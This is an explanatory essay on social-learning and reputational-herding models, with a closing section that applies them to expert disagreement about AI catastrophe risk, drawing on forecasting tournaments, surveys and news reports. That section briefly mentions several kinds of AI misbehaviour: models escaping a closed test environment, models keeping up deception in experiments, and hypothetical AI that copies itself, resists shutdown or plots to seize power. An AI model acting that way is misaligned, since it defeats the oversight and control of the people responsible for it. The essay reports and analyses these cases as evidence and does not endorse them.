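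Cascades end only if the belief that the seed is good drifts back to a level at which farmers use their signals. Suppose reversals are not symmetric, and the seed is bad 90% of the time in the long run. The belief then drifts towards 10%, where a signal of accuracy 0.7 can't change anyone's choice, and farmers may reject the seed forever. A safe third option can also keep a cascade from ending. If planting a mixture always yields 0.75, compared with 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one, farmers with a belief of 50% choose the mixture whatever their signals.

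### Switching more often than the state

In *Action Volatility in a Changing World*, Huang (2026) proves for almost the same model that actions switch more often than the state, but less often than private signals, whenever the state is stable enough for temporary cascades to occur. This is surprising because such cascades might be expected to make crowds change their minds too rarely.

For example, suppose signals have accuracy 0.8 and the state changes once every 100 seasons on average. Signals then change about every three seasons. A cascade lasts at most 19 seasons, and outside a cascade, the next farmer has at least a 32% chance of going against the crowd. One such choice is enough to reverse the public belief, as in the overturning principle. Huang calculates that switches must therefore be less than 44 seasons apart on average.

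Many of these switches happen even though the truth has not changed. In the table above, the seed is still about as likely to be good as bad if the seventh farmer rejects it. So a change in what everyone is doing is weaker evidence of a change in the world than it may seem.

However, well-informed people can also switch often. If farmers could see all past signals instead of past choices, they would be better informed and cascades would disappear. In Huang's simulation with signals that were right 60% of the time and a 1% chance of change, seeing past signals made farmers switch about 50% more often. It made them switch less when signals were very accurate and the state changed almost as often as signals were wrong.

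### Why even rare changes limit learning

*Stationary social learning in a changing environment* (Lévy, Pęski and Vieille, 2024) shows that the problem usually persists even as changes become rarer. In the paper's model, a very large population of farmers acts each season. Each farmer sees a random sample of last season's choices, decides whether to pay for a private test, and then chooses.

Suppose each farmer sees one earlier choice, a right choice is worth 1, and a test of accuracy 0.7 costs 0.05. A farmer who tests and follows the result gets 0.65 on average. If copying were right more than 65% of the time, nobody would test. Choices would then stop responding to changes in the state, and after enough of them copying would be right only half the time. So copying can't be right more than 65% of the time.

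| Chance of change per season | Farmers who test | Copying is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 65% |
| 1% | 6% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 65% |

As the state becomes more stable, fewer farmers test, and copying gets no more accurate. Everyone's payoff is 0.65, the same as if they couldn't observe anyone else. Free tests would raise it only to 0.7, which a farmer could also get without observing others.

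Banerjee and Fudenberg found that seeing two earlier choices can be enough for everyone to end up right when the state is fixed, but it doesn't help at all in this example, where the state changes. Suppose farmers copy when the two choices match and test only when they differ. When adopters are rare, almost every farmer who sees one also sees a rejecter, and so tests. Since each farmer has two chances to see an adopter, the share of adopters is multiplied by 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 in a season when the seed is good and by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 in a season when it is bad.

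After one season in each state, the minority's share is 84% of what it was. Over many changes of state, the minority shrinks to nothing and the population gets stuck on one action. Matching choices then carry no information, so Lévy and colleagues conclude that even farmers who see them must remain willing to test, which again limits copying to 65% accuracy.

More accurate tests can make the population less responsive. At an accuracy of 0.9, the two multipliers are 1.8 and 0.2, so one season of each shrinks the minority to 36% of its original size. Nearly everyone who tests gets the same answer, so once the majority is right, the minority shrinks quickly and few dissenters remain to start the next shift. For larger samples, Lévy and colleagues prove that if tests are accurate and cheap enough and changes are rare, there is an equilibrium in which farmers gain nothing from seeing others. Their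 calculations for samples of three show some gain when tests are weak, but learning remains incomplete.

The exception is when tests are free and private beliefs are unbounded. Accuracy then approaches 100% as changes become rarer, consistent with the results for a fixed state, but it does so slowly. If farmers have the unbounded signals from the earlier examples and each observe one choice, they are wrong 8.3% of the time when the chance of change is 1%, and 1% of the time when it is 0.01%.

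### Why the majority lags behind

When changes are rare and each farmer sees at least two other farmers' choices, nearly everyone makes the same choice at nearly all times. This agreement delays the response after the state changes, because most farmers see only matching choices and copy them, so hardly anyone tests. Once differing choices are common enough to appear in many samples, more farmers test and the shift speeds up.

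Suppose one farmer in a million is adopting when the seed turns good, and the share of adopters then grows as in the example with two observed choices. The share takes about 28 seasons to reach 1%, but only 23 more to reach 99%. For most of the first 28 seasons, someone watching the population would see almost no sign of the change.

In an earlier version of the paper, Lévy, Pęski and Vieille (2022) calculate what share of the time a population spends in an outdated consensus. With two observed choices and the same tests as before, the share is about 35% when changes are rare. It doesn't shrink as changes become rarer still, so the lag grows roughly in proportion to how long each state lasts.

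With samples of three and very accurate tests, a farmer who sees two rejections and one adoption should therefore think that adoption is more likely to be right. If tests are 99% accurate, a small minority shrinks by about 97% each season when the majority is right and almost triples when the majority is wrong. A minority that shows up in a sample is thus more likely to be growing than shrinking.

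A planner who could tell farmers when to test could almost eliminate the lag. Farmers who saw only matching choices would test with a probability about equal to the chance of a change, and those who saw more divided choices would test more often. The lag would grow only logarithmically with the time between changes, and very few farmers would be testing at any moment. But farmers wouldn't follow this plan voluntarily. If it worked, the majority would almost always be right, so a farmer who saw matching choices would do better to copy them and save the cost of the test.

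### Telling new information from old

People who state estimates instead of choosing between two actions face another problem, because each estimate mixes new evidence with what its author learned from older estimates. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2023), in *Learning from Neighbours about a Changing State*, study agents who estimate a number that drifts over time, such as a market price. Each agent has a private signal about the number's current value and sees neighbours' estimates from the period before. An agent can at best learn last period's value from others, and the paper examines how close agents come to learning it.

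In a simplified version of their example, many news outlets know that the price of grain was 100 two weeks ago. Last week it rose to 110, and each outlet has its own noisy evidence of this. If they all give equal weight to the old price and their own evidence, their estimates will average 105. A reader who sees only these estimates can't tell whether the price went from 100 to 110 or from 104 to 106. Adding more outlets would average out the errors in their private evidence, but the estimates would still average 105.

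Now suppose half of the outlets have weaker evidence and give it a weight of 20%. Their estimates average 102, while the better-informed outlets, which give their evidence a weight of 50%, still average 105. The averages differ by 3 and the weights by 0.3, so the price must have risen by 3/0.3 = 10. The reader can now work out that it went from 100 to 110. In effect, the reader gives the less-informed outlets a negative weight, using their estimates to subtract the old information from the other outlets' estimates.

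Dasaratha and colleagues prove that a broad class of large random networks has an equilibrium in which everyone learns last period's value almost exactly, if each agent has many neighbours of at least two kinds, with private signals of different precision. As the population size n grows, the variance of the agents' errors shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the fastest possible rate in these networks.

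If everyone's signals are equally precise and everyone sees everyone, the errors never disappear, however large the group. The loss can be severe when the state is persistent and signals are weak. Suppose a price follows a random walk, and the error in each private signal has 100 times the variance of a one-week price change. In a large group, the paper's formula gives estimates with about seven times the error variance they would have if everyone knew last week's price. Differences in whom people observe help much less than differences in the precision of their signals.

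Making one person's evidence worse can therefore help everyone, including that person. If one member of such a group has almost no private evidence, their estimate reveals the old shared information, which the others can subtract. Giving everyone better evidence can hurt if it also makes them more alike.

The theorem applies to very large groups, in which any difference in precision is enough. In smaller groups the difference has to be substantial. *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, calculates the effect by simulating signals and behaviour on the real social networks of 43 Indian villages. The villages have about 212 people each and 19 links per person. When the 8% of people without electricity had much noisier signals than the rest, the typical person with electricity tracked the state better in the vast majority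 of villages.

These gains depend on people recognising that their neighbours' estimates share old information. People who treat the estimates as independent give every one positive weight, so they can't subtract the old information. Some simple averaging rules can still lead them to the truth if the state is fixed and they have enough neighbours. But Dasaratha and colleagues show that when the state changes, people who make this mistake never come close to knowing last period's value, however many neighbours they have.

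## Experts who care about their reputation

In nearly all the models so far, people choose what they think is right, and any beliefs they state are honest. But if clients or employers judge professional experts by what they say, the experts may help their careers by saying something they don't believe.

### Why a second expert hides a contrary signal

In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed that managers may copy one another and ignore their own information to protect their reputations. Suppose two managers, each running a farm for its owner, decide in turn whether to plant a new seed that is equally likely to be good or bad. Half of all managers are able and get signals that are right 80% of the time. The rest get pure noise, which is right 50% of the time. Nobody, including the managers, knows who is able.

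After the harvest, everyone learns whether the seed was good. The owners use this and both managers' decisions to judge the probability that each manager is able. This probability is the manager's reputation, and the managers care only about their reputations.

The crucial assumption is that able managers see the same evidence. In the simplest version, two able managers always get the same signal, while other managers get independent noise.

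1. The first manager gets a "good" signal and plants the seed, since following the signal gives the best chance of being right.
2. The second manager gets a "bad" signal. Each signal is right 65% of the time on average, so the two cancel out and the odds are even again.
3. Suppose the owners expect the second manager to follow the signal. Refusing to plant would then reveal that the two signals differ, which means that the managers can't both be able.

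The table shows the second manager's reputation after the harvest.

| Second manager's decision | Seed was good | Seed was bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants, like the first | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Refuses | 13% | 53% | 33% |

The second manager therefore plants. The owners can foresee this, so they learn nothing from the decision and the manager's reputation stays at 50%, which is better than 33%. In *Reputational Herding* (2011), Moreno de Barreda calls this sharing the blame. A manager who is wrong along with the first keeps a reputation of 46%, but one who is wrong alone falls to 13%. Even a dissenter who is right has a lower reputation than a manager who is right along with the first.

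### Whether experts must see the same evidence

If the able managers' signals are instead independent given the state, a manager's reputation depends only on whether the decision was right. It is 62% after a right decision and 29% after a wrong one, whatever the first manager did. With even odds, the second manager is indifferent between planting and refusing. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that herding requires correlated signals.

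Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* that this tie occurs only because the starting odds are exactly even. If the seed instead starts with a 55% chance of being good, the chance returns to 55% after one "good" and one "bad" signal, so planting is more likely to be right. Planting gives the second manager an expected reputation of 47%, compared with 43% for refusing.

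The owner may lose from this. If a good seed gains the owner 1 and a bad one loses 2, planting is worthwhile after one "good" signal but loses 0.35 on average after the "bad" one. The manager plants anyway, because their reputation depends on how often they are right, not on how much the owner gains or loses.

With independent signals, the second manager imitates the first for much the same reason as a farmer in a cascade. The first manager's choice has made one answer more likely. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that a long enough line of such managers always herds eventually, whatever the starting odds. Correlated signals give managers another reason to conform.

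That further reason can be decisive when managers have some idea of their own ability. In the example with even odds, suppose the second manager has private reasons to think they are able. Dissent is worthwhile only if they are at least 55% sure of this when signals are independent, or at least 67% sure when evidence is shared.

### Why experts can't credibly report exact beliefs

In Lee's model, a group that states exact beliefs can learn the truth from very weak signals, but this depends on the speakers having a reason to be honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show in *The strategy of professional forecasting* that experts who want to seem well informed have no reason to be honest.

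Suppose the public forecast for a seed's yield is 100, and an expert has an equally precise private reading of 120. The expert's honest estimate is then 110. If listeners assume forecasts are honest, they will infer from a forecast of 110 that the reading was 120. But the expert expects a yield of about 110, so a reading of 120 will probably look too high after the harvest. The expert therefore forecasts 105, so that listeners infer a reading of 110.

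Listeners who understood this could infer a reading of 120 from a forecast of 105, but the expert would then want to shade the forecast further. No rule that lets listeners recover the exact reading can last, because under any such rule an expert with a reading of 120 prefers the forecast that listeners associate with 110.

The experts can still communicate something, for example by saying only whether their reading was above or below 100. An expert with a reading of 120 has no reason to lie about this, since "above" is more likely to look right. Listeners then expect a yield of about 111 after "above" and 89 after "below". This report reduces the variance of the public forecast by 32%, compared with 50% for an honest estimate.

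Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, prove that fully honest reporting is impossible for almost all starting beliefs and almost all ways of valuing reputation, if signals vary continuously and reveal something about ability. It is possible in special cases, such as when there is no public information to lean towards.

When signals are only "good" or "bad", experts can report honestly until the public belief exceeds the average accuracy of their signals. If this accuracy is 70%, their reports become uninformative once "good" signals lead by two. The group then ends up right about 84% of the time. Farmers can do just as well when they see one another's choices and follow their own signals if indifferent, even though the experts can state any probability.

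Evaluators can solve this problem with a fixed scoring rule. If they commit in advance to judging forecasts only by the size of their errors, the expert does best by reporting the honest forecast of 110. Experts shade their forecasts only when evaluators try to infer how good the experts' evidence was.

### When experts exaggerate instead

Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) note in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* that the most accurate forecaster gets a disproportionate share of public attention. The best forecaster therefore often gains much more than the second best. Ottaviani and Sørensen model this as a contest in which many forecasters compete for a single prize, which goes to the closest forecast.

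If the others report honestly, their forecasts cluster around the public forecast of 100. An expert with an honest estimate of 110 can forecast slightly higher and barely reduce the chance of being exactly right, because that chance is nearly flat around its peak. The number of rivals nearby falls more quickly, so the move is worthwhile. When everyone reasons this way, each expert gives their private reading a weight of 62% instead of 50%, and this expert forecasts 112.4.

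| What the expert wants | Forecast after a reading of 120 |
|---|---|
| The smallest error | 110 |
| To seem well informed, when listeners are naive | 105 |
| To seem well informed, when listeners understand the incentive | "Above 100" |
| To win a prize for the closest forecast | 112.4 |

In principle, the contest loses no information, because a reader who knows the weight can recover the reading from the forecast. But someone who takes the forecasts at face value will see more disagreement than the evidence supports. If each reading has 100 times the variance of the public forecast, the experts know almost nothing beyond what the public knows. Honest forecasts then have a standard deviation of about 2, but contest forecasts have one of about 19, which makes them nearly as spread out as the possible yields.

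In *Reputational cheap talk*, experts who care about their ability relative to others behave the same way as experts who care only about their own, as long as their signals are independent and their payoff is an average over everyone's possible abilities. A prize that goes entirely to the top forecaster doesn't meet the second condition.

Experts who know their own ability may also exaggerate, because able experts tend to have more extreme beliefs. Suppose able experts are right 90% of the time, others are right 60% of the time, and the public is 95% sure that the seed is good. An able expert with a "bad" signal still thinks the seed is 68% likely to be good, but in the most informative equilibrium calls it bad, because dissent is a sign of ability. Some less able experts with "bad" signals do the same, so dissent isn't proof of ability.

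In Ivanik and Lukyanov's model, a direct reward for unpopular recommendations can encourage analysts to do research, but a small reward works only while the public is unsure. Suppose being right is worth 1 and the reward for a recommendation that nobody else has made is 0.5. That reward can make an analyst indifferent between two recommendations only when the public belief is between 25% and 75%. Near certainty, analysts follow the crowd without doing any research.

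When an analyst does no research, even a dissenting recommendation contains no new evidence, because observers can predict it from the public record.

### Evidence from analysts and forecasters

Young analysts have more to lose from standing out. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate earnings forecasts. Among equally accurate analysts, the inexperienced ones were also more likely to lose their jobs after forecasts that departed from the consensus. In an earlier version of the study (1998), older analysts deviated more from the consensus and tended to forecast earlier.

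Macroeconomic forecasters show a similar pattern. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a 2002 study by Lamont in which older forecasters deviated more from the consensus. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts with more experience, a better record or a larger employer were bolder. These patterns fit the theory, since experienced experts probably know their own ability better and have less to fear from one mistake. But differences in boldness among experts don't show whether experts as a whole lean towards the consensus or away from it.

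Forecast errors are more informative about this. Nobody can predict from an honest forecast whether it will prove too high or too low. In the yield example, the shaded forecast of 105 is too low by 5 on average, and the contest forecast of 112.4 is too high by 2.4. So if experts exaggerate, forecasts above the consensus will tend to be too high and forecasts below it too low.

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, developed a test of this kind for analysts' earnings forecasts. It accounts for information shared among analysts and for industry-wide surprises, both of which had made earlier results hard to interpret. They found that the forecasts were biased away from the consensus. The contest model predicts this bias, but analysts who overrated their own evidence would also produce it.

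Stock recommendations seem to show the opposite. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that share prices reacted more strongly to revisions that moved away from the consensus, and concluded that investors recognise a tendency to herd. Emory Business (2011), in *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors*, gives the average abnormal returns on the day of the revision:

| Revision | Towards the consensus | Away from the consensus |
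|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | +1.75% | +2.15% |
| Downgrade | −2.4% | −4% |

The two findings can both be right, because earnings forecasts are exact numbers that others can soon check and rank, as in a contest, whereas a recommendation to buy or sell is coarse and harder to score. *Herding among security analysts* (Welch, 2000) also found that a recommendation influences the next two analysts, and that the consensus has no more influence when it predicts later prices correctly than when it doesn't.

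Some of this conformity may not come from concern for reputation, because people also follow others to be more accurate. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* examined forecasts of 1,317 quarterly earnings announcements by 471 firms. Forecasters who looked at earlier forecasts before making their own were more accurate individually, but they gave too little weight to their private information, which made the consensus less accurate.

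Employers may also reward optimism as well as accuracy. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik found that, among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus had better career outcomes. When analysts covered shares that their own firm had underwritten, their career outcomes depended less on accuracy and more on optimism.

Withholding forecasters' names may not make them report honestly, although some surveys do so for that reason. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a 1997 analysis by Stark, which suggests that forecasters in one anonymous survey face similar incentives to forecasters in public surveys.

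### When conclusive evidence stays hidden

Unbounded private beliefs lead a group to the truth only if people act on strong evidence where others can see. Ottaviani and Sørensen give an example in which concern for reputation prevents this, even when the evidence is conclusive.

Suppose half of all experts are able. Able experts find conclusive proof about the seed 15% of the time, and the others find it 10% of the time. Experts who find no proof get an ordinary signal that is right 70% of the time. The first expert calls the seed good, but the second has proof that it is bad. Everyone will eventually learn the truth and judge the experts, but farmers have to choose before then. The table shows the second expert's reputation if evaluators expect experts with proof to reveal it.

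| Second expert's report | Independent signals | Able experts always get the same signal |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals that the seed is bad | 60% | 44% |
| Agrees that it is good | 49% | 51% |

When experts' signals are independent, an expert who has proof reveals it, and a long line of such experts always learns the truth. When able experts share the same evidence, a second expert who contradicts the first shows that at least one of them isn't able. Less able experts find proof almost as often as able ones, so having proof doesn't make up for the harm to the second expert's reputation, and the second expert doesn't reveal it.

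Later experts learn nothing from the second expert's agreement and face the same choice, so they also keep quiet about any proof they have. If the seed is bad, the first expert wrongly calls it good 26% of the time. Every later expert then agrees, even though about one in eight has proof that the seed is bad. The second expert would reveal such proof if able experts found it more than 19% of the time.

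The example assumes that experts can't show their proof to anyone else. If others could check the proof immediately, it wouldn't matter who had found it. Concern for reputation is therefore most likely to make experts suppress strong evidence when the evidence is their own judgement, which others must take on trust until the outcome is known.

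## Do experts on AI catastrophe meet the conditions?

People judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe are in a position like the farmers'. They face a question nobody can answer yet, each has some evidence of their own, and each sees what many of the others say and do. The models apply to them only if the state and the actions are definite.

The state here is whether an AI catastrophe happens by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of over a tenth of the world's population within five years.

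The actions include stating a probability, signing a letter, taking or leaving a job, and funding one project instead of another. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes two examples. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of those companies, and publicly accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

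What people can learn from others depends on which actions they see. In Lee's model, people who state exact probabilities can learn from very weak evidence, so a limit on the strength of evidence doesn't prevent learning. But signing a letter is a yes-or-no choice, and someone who puts the risk at 2% may sign the same letter as someone who puts it at 50%. Signing also depends on how much risk a person will accept, so two people who agree on the probability can still act differently. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey on AI and national security, 61% of respondents thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the limit they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI.

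### What experts say about the risk

Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ by factors of hundreds, and long discussion has barely reduced the gap. For eight weeks in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. It reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a version of which appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions, and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by members of the effective altruism movement.

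The participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% therefore requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 832/4, or about 208. Seven independent signals of accuracy 0.7 would be enough if they all pointed towards danger. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median odds rose by a factor of 1.2 and the concerned group's fell by a factor of 1.3. Both shifts are smaller than the effect of one such signal, and many participants didn't attribute their shifts to arguments they heard during the project.

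An earlier and larger tournament had the same outcome. According to Hadshar, it ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

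The institute now also runs a standing panel of experts who make forecasts every month. It had 339 chosen members when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In the wave of May and June 2026, panellists estimated the risk of a catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

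| Expert median probability of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report much higher figures, but for a much broader outcome. They ran a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts they recruited, 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. On average they gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities if current practices continued. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, whereas 10% of humanity is about 800 million people, so the figure doesn't contradict the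 2026 panel's 1%.

The table compares the answers about outcomes closer to the definition used here. The 2023 survey asked AI researchers about human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports its results.

| Study | Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% (medians) |
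| 2023 collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Concerned 20%, sceptics 0.12% (medians) |
| 2023 survey of AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

None of these samples is random. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that people who rate only their own specialities may be especially worried about those.

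### Whether the evidence has a ceiling

One reason to think private evidence is bounded is that no test can prove a catastrophe will happen before it does. Suppose an experiment proved that an AI system could copy itself and resist being shut down. Such systems might also exist in futures without a catastrophe, because people might contain them. If they exist in one in ten of those futures, the proof has a likelihood ratio of at most 10, even if every catastrophe involves such a system. In general, proof of one step on the way to a catastrophe has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of that step if no catastrophe follows.

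This limit can be very low. Both groups in the 2023 collaboration gave AI about a 90% chance of exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Proof that such AI was coming would therefore multiply a sceptic's odds of catastrophe by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. This may be why the Forecasting Research Institute found that many questions about AI capabilities did little to explain the disagreement.

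Judging by the 2026 panel's medians, the speed of progress is more informative. The odds of a catastrophe by 2100 are 1 to 49 if progress is slow and 1 to 9 if it is rapid. These differ by a factor of about 5.4, which is still far below 208.

The participants in the 2023 collaboration also looked for the most informative questions that would have answers by 2030. Learning the answer to one of the best questions should close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, on average. For at least half of the people in each group, the answer to some question would be at least 5–10% as informative as knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

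Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains why precise experimental results can leave the risk of catastrophe uncertain. In one experiment, AI models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, and in another they recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. Neither result shows how a real crisis would unfold or how far people would defer to an AI system. A catastrophe would resolve the uncertainty, but too late for anyone to use that evidence to prevent it.

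Experts also share much of their evidence, because they read the same papers and test results. This doesn't by itself limit how strong a private signal can be, but it means each expert's choice reveals less that the others don't already know.

However, private beliefs are bounded only if there is a limit to how strong any possible signal can be, including the results of experiments that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose a laboratory would find an AI system carrying out an elaborate plan to seize power in half of the futures with a catastrophe, but in only one in a thousand of the others. That finding would have a likelihood ratio of 500, enough to raise a sceptic's probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to nearly 38%.

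Some important evidence does originate inside companies. Lichtenberg reports that the employees' letter followed an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment. Outsiders can't know what else the companies have found, but they can look at insiders' estimates of the risk. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance that things go very badly. Insiders with conclusive proof of danger would presumably give much higher figures.

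But these moderate figures don't rule out strong private evidence. Someone who now says 10% may have seen no evidence if they started there, but if they started at the sceptics' 0.12%, they must have seen evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 92.

As with the farmers, no data can settle whether there is a ceiling, but the tests that the 2023 participants identified were weak. By inference from the models, this suggests that a group relying on yes-or-no actions could stay wrong for a long time.

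### Proof of danger and proof of safety

A single incident can be strong evidence of danger, but evidence of safety usually builds up slowly. Suppose a serious warning incident has a 20% chance of occurring each year if AI is on course for a catastrophe and a 2% chance otherwise. One incident then multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 10. A year without one divides them by 0.98/0.8, or about 1.2, so it takes more than eleven years without an incident to offset the effect of one.

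Evidence of safety also has to cover more than one route to catastrophe. Axios describes two main ones. People could use AI to make weapons or attack infrastructure, or an AI system could escape human control. A method for making AI systems reliably obedient would help with the second route but could leave the first open. Evidence of danger needs to cover only one route, though it must also show that society would fail to block it.

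The two groups in the 2023 collaboration wanted different kinds of evidence. The questions most informative to the concerned group were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Those most informative to the sceptics were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. One question mattered to both groups: whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if the evaluator found this, and the concerned group would be reassured if it didn't.

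Neither side needs to expect such evidence soon. A rational person's expected future estimate equals their present one, so someone at 0.12% must think there is at most a 0.6% chance that their estimate will ever reach 20%. Someone at 20% can think it up to 80% likely that their estimate will eventually fall to 0.12%, but they may expect this to take many years.

If evidence of danger can be arbitrarily strong but evidence of safety cannot, the theorem for one-sided evidence applies. Rational experts who saw one another's choices would eventually correct a mistaken belief that AI is safe, but they might never correct a mistaken belief that it is dangerous. The first correction could still take longer than the time available to prevent a catastrophe.

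### Different starting points

Under Aumann's theorem, people with the same prior probabilities can't knowingly disagree. The two groups in the 2023 collaboration knew that they disagreed and could summarise each other's arguments well, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions failed. The assumption of common priors is an obvious candidate. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls this assumption problematic for real disagreements, and adds that people may find it hard to make their honest estimates common knowledge.

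The groups reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which would make rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from cases in which less intelligent species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as many large mammals did after humans spread.

If two people start with different priors but agree about the strength of every piece of evidence, the ratio between their odds stays fixed. If one starts at 0.12% and the other at 20%, their odds will always differ by a factor of 208. Weak evidence would leave their probabilities far apart, but strong enough evidence can bring them together. Public evidence of danger with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would take the first person to 55% and the second to 99.6%, and more such evidence would take both close to certainty.

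But the groups also disagreed about what should count as evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting and wanted real-world demonstrations. This disagreement is closer to the vaccine example, in which two communities draw opposite conclusions from the same data because their expectations differ.

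Part of the disagreement is about timing and definitions. When the question covered the next thousand years and included steep falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The ratio between their odds fell from 208 to about 1.6. The median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

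*Why They Disagree*, a study of podcast conversations about AI risk, sorts the premises behind disagreements into four types: definitional, factual, causal and moral. More evidence can help with the factual and causal premises, but people who agree on those may still mean different things by "catastrophe".

### Whether the evidence is independent

Two hundred experts provide much less than two hundred pieces of evidence if they share their sources. Suppose the errors in any two experts' estimates have a correlation of ρ. The average of n estimates is then as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

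n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 272 experts and a correlation of 0.1, the result is about 10, and adding more experts can't raise it above 10. Nobody knows the real correlation, so this only shows how much a small correlation could matter.

The way researchers recruit experts gives some reason to suspect that the experts' evidence overlaps. In the 2023 collaboration, people from one funder and one movement chose the concerned group. Saeri and colleagues recruited partly by asking participants to nominate colleagues. But their panel covered 37 countries, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a mix of academics, policymakers, safety researchers and people who manage risk in large companies. Neither shared contacts nor varied employers are enough to establish whether the experts' evidence is independent.

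Participants in the 2023 collaboration also paid attention to one another. For both groups, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Following peers is sensible if they have found something new. But if ten colleagues change their minds after reading the same paper, counting them as ten separate pieces of evidence is redundancy neglect.

Shared AI tools could make the overlap much larger. If 25 experts judge a question independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all instead adopt the answer of one AI system that is right 90% of the time, each expert becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 90% of the time, and adding experts doesn't help. Their unanimous answer then has a likelihood ratio of 9, but an observer who thought they had worked independently would be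 practically certain it was right.

This is an inference, and none of the studies measured how much experts rely on AI systems when they judge AI risk. But researchers who study expert opinion already use these systems. Saeri and colleagues used language models to help summarise the comments that panellists read between rounds, although the panellists also received the original comments and the researchers checked the summaries. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used Anthropic's Claude to extract objections from 42 interviews and turned the main ones into survey questions. Neither case shows that the tool biased anyone's answers.

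AI systems can change firmly held beliefs on other subjects. According to *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, earlier work found that a personalised conversation with an AI system substantially and durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. If many experts consulted the same system about AI risk, an error in its answers could shift all their views in the same direction. The system's developer would also have a financial interest in what they concluded.

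### What others can see of an expert's reasons

Listeners can infer someone's evidence from a stated probability only if they know that person's prior. Farmers can work out each new signal because they share a prior and know what information every earlier report contained. When an AI expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, listeners don't know the expert's prior or what information earlier experts' estimates contained.

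Lohn argues that a single probability also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. He suggests asking for three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Someone who gives a probability of 25% might answer 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. A person who gives the second set of answers has almost no evidence either way. Axios makes a similar point about AI companies, where 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

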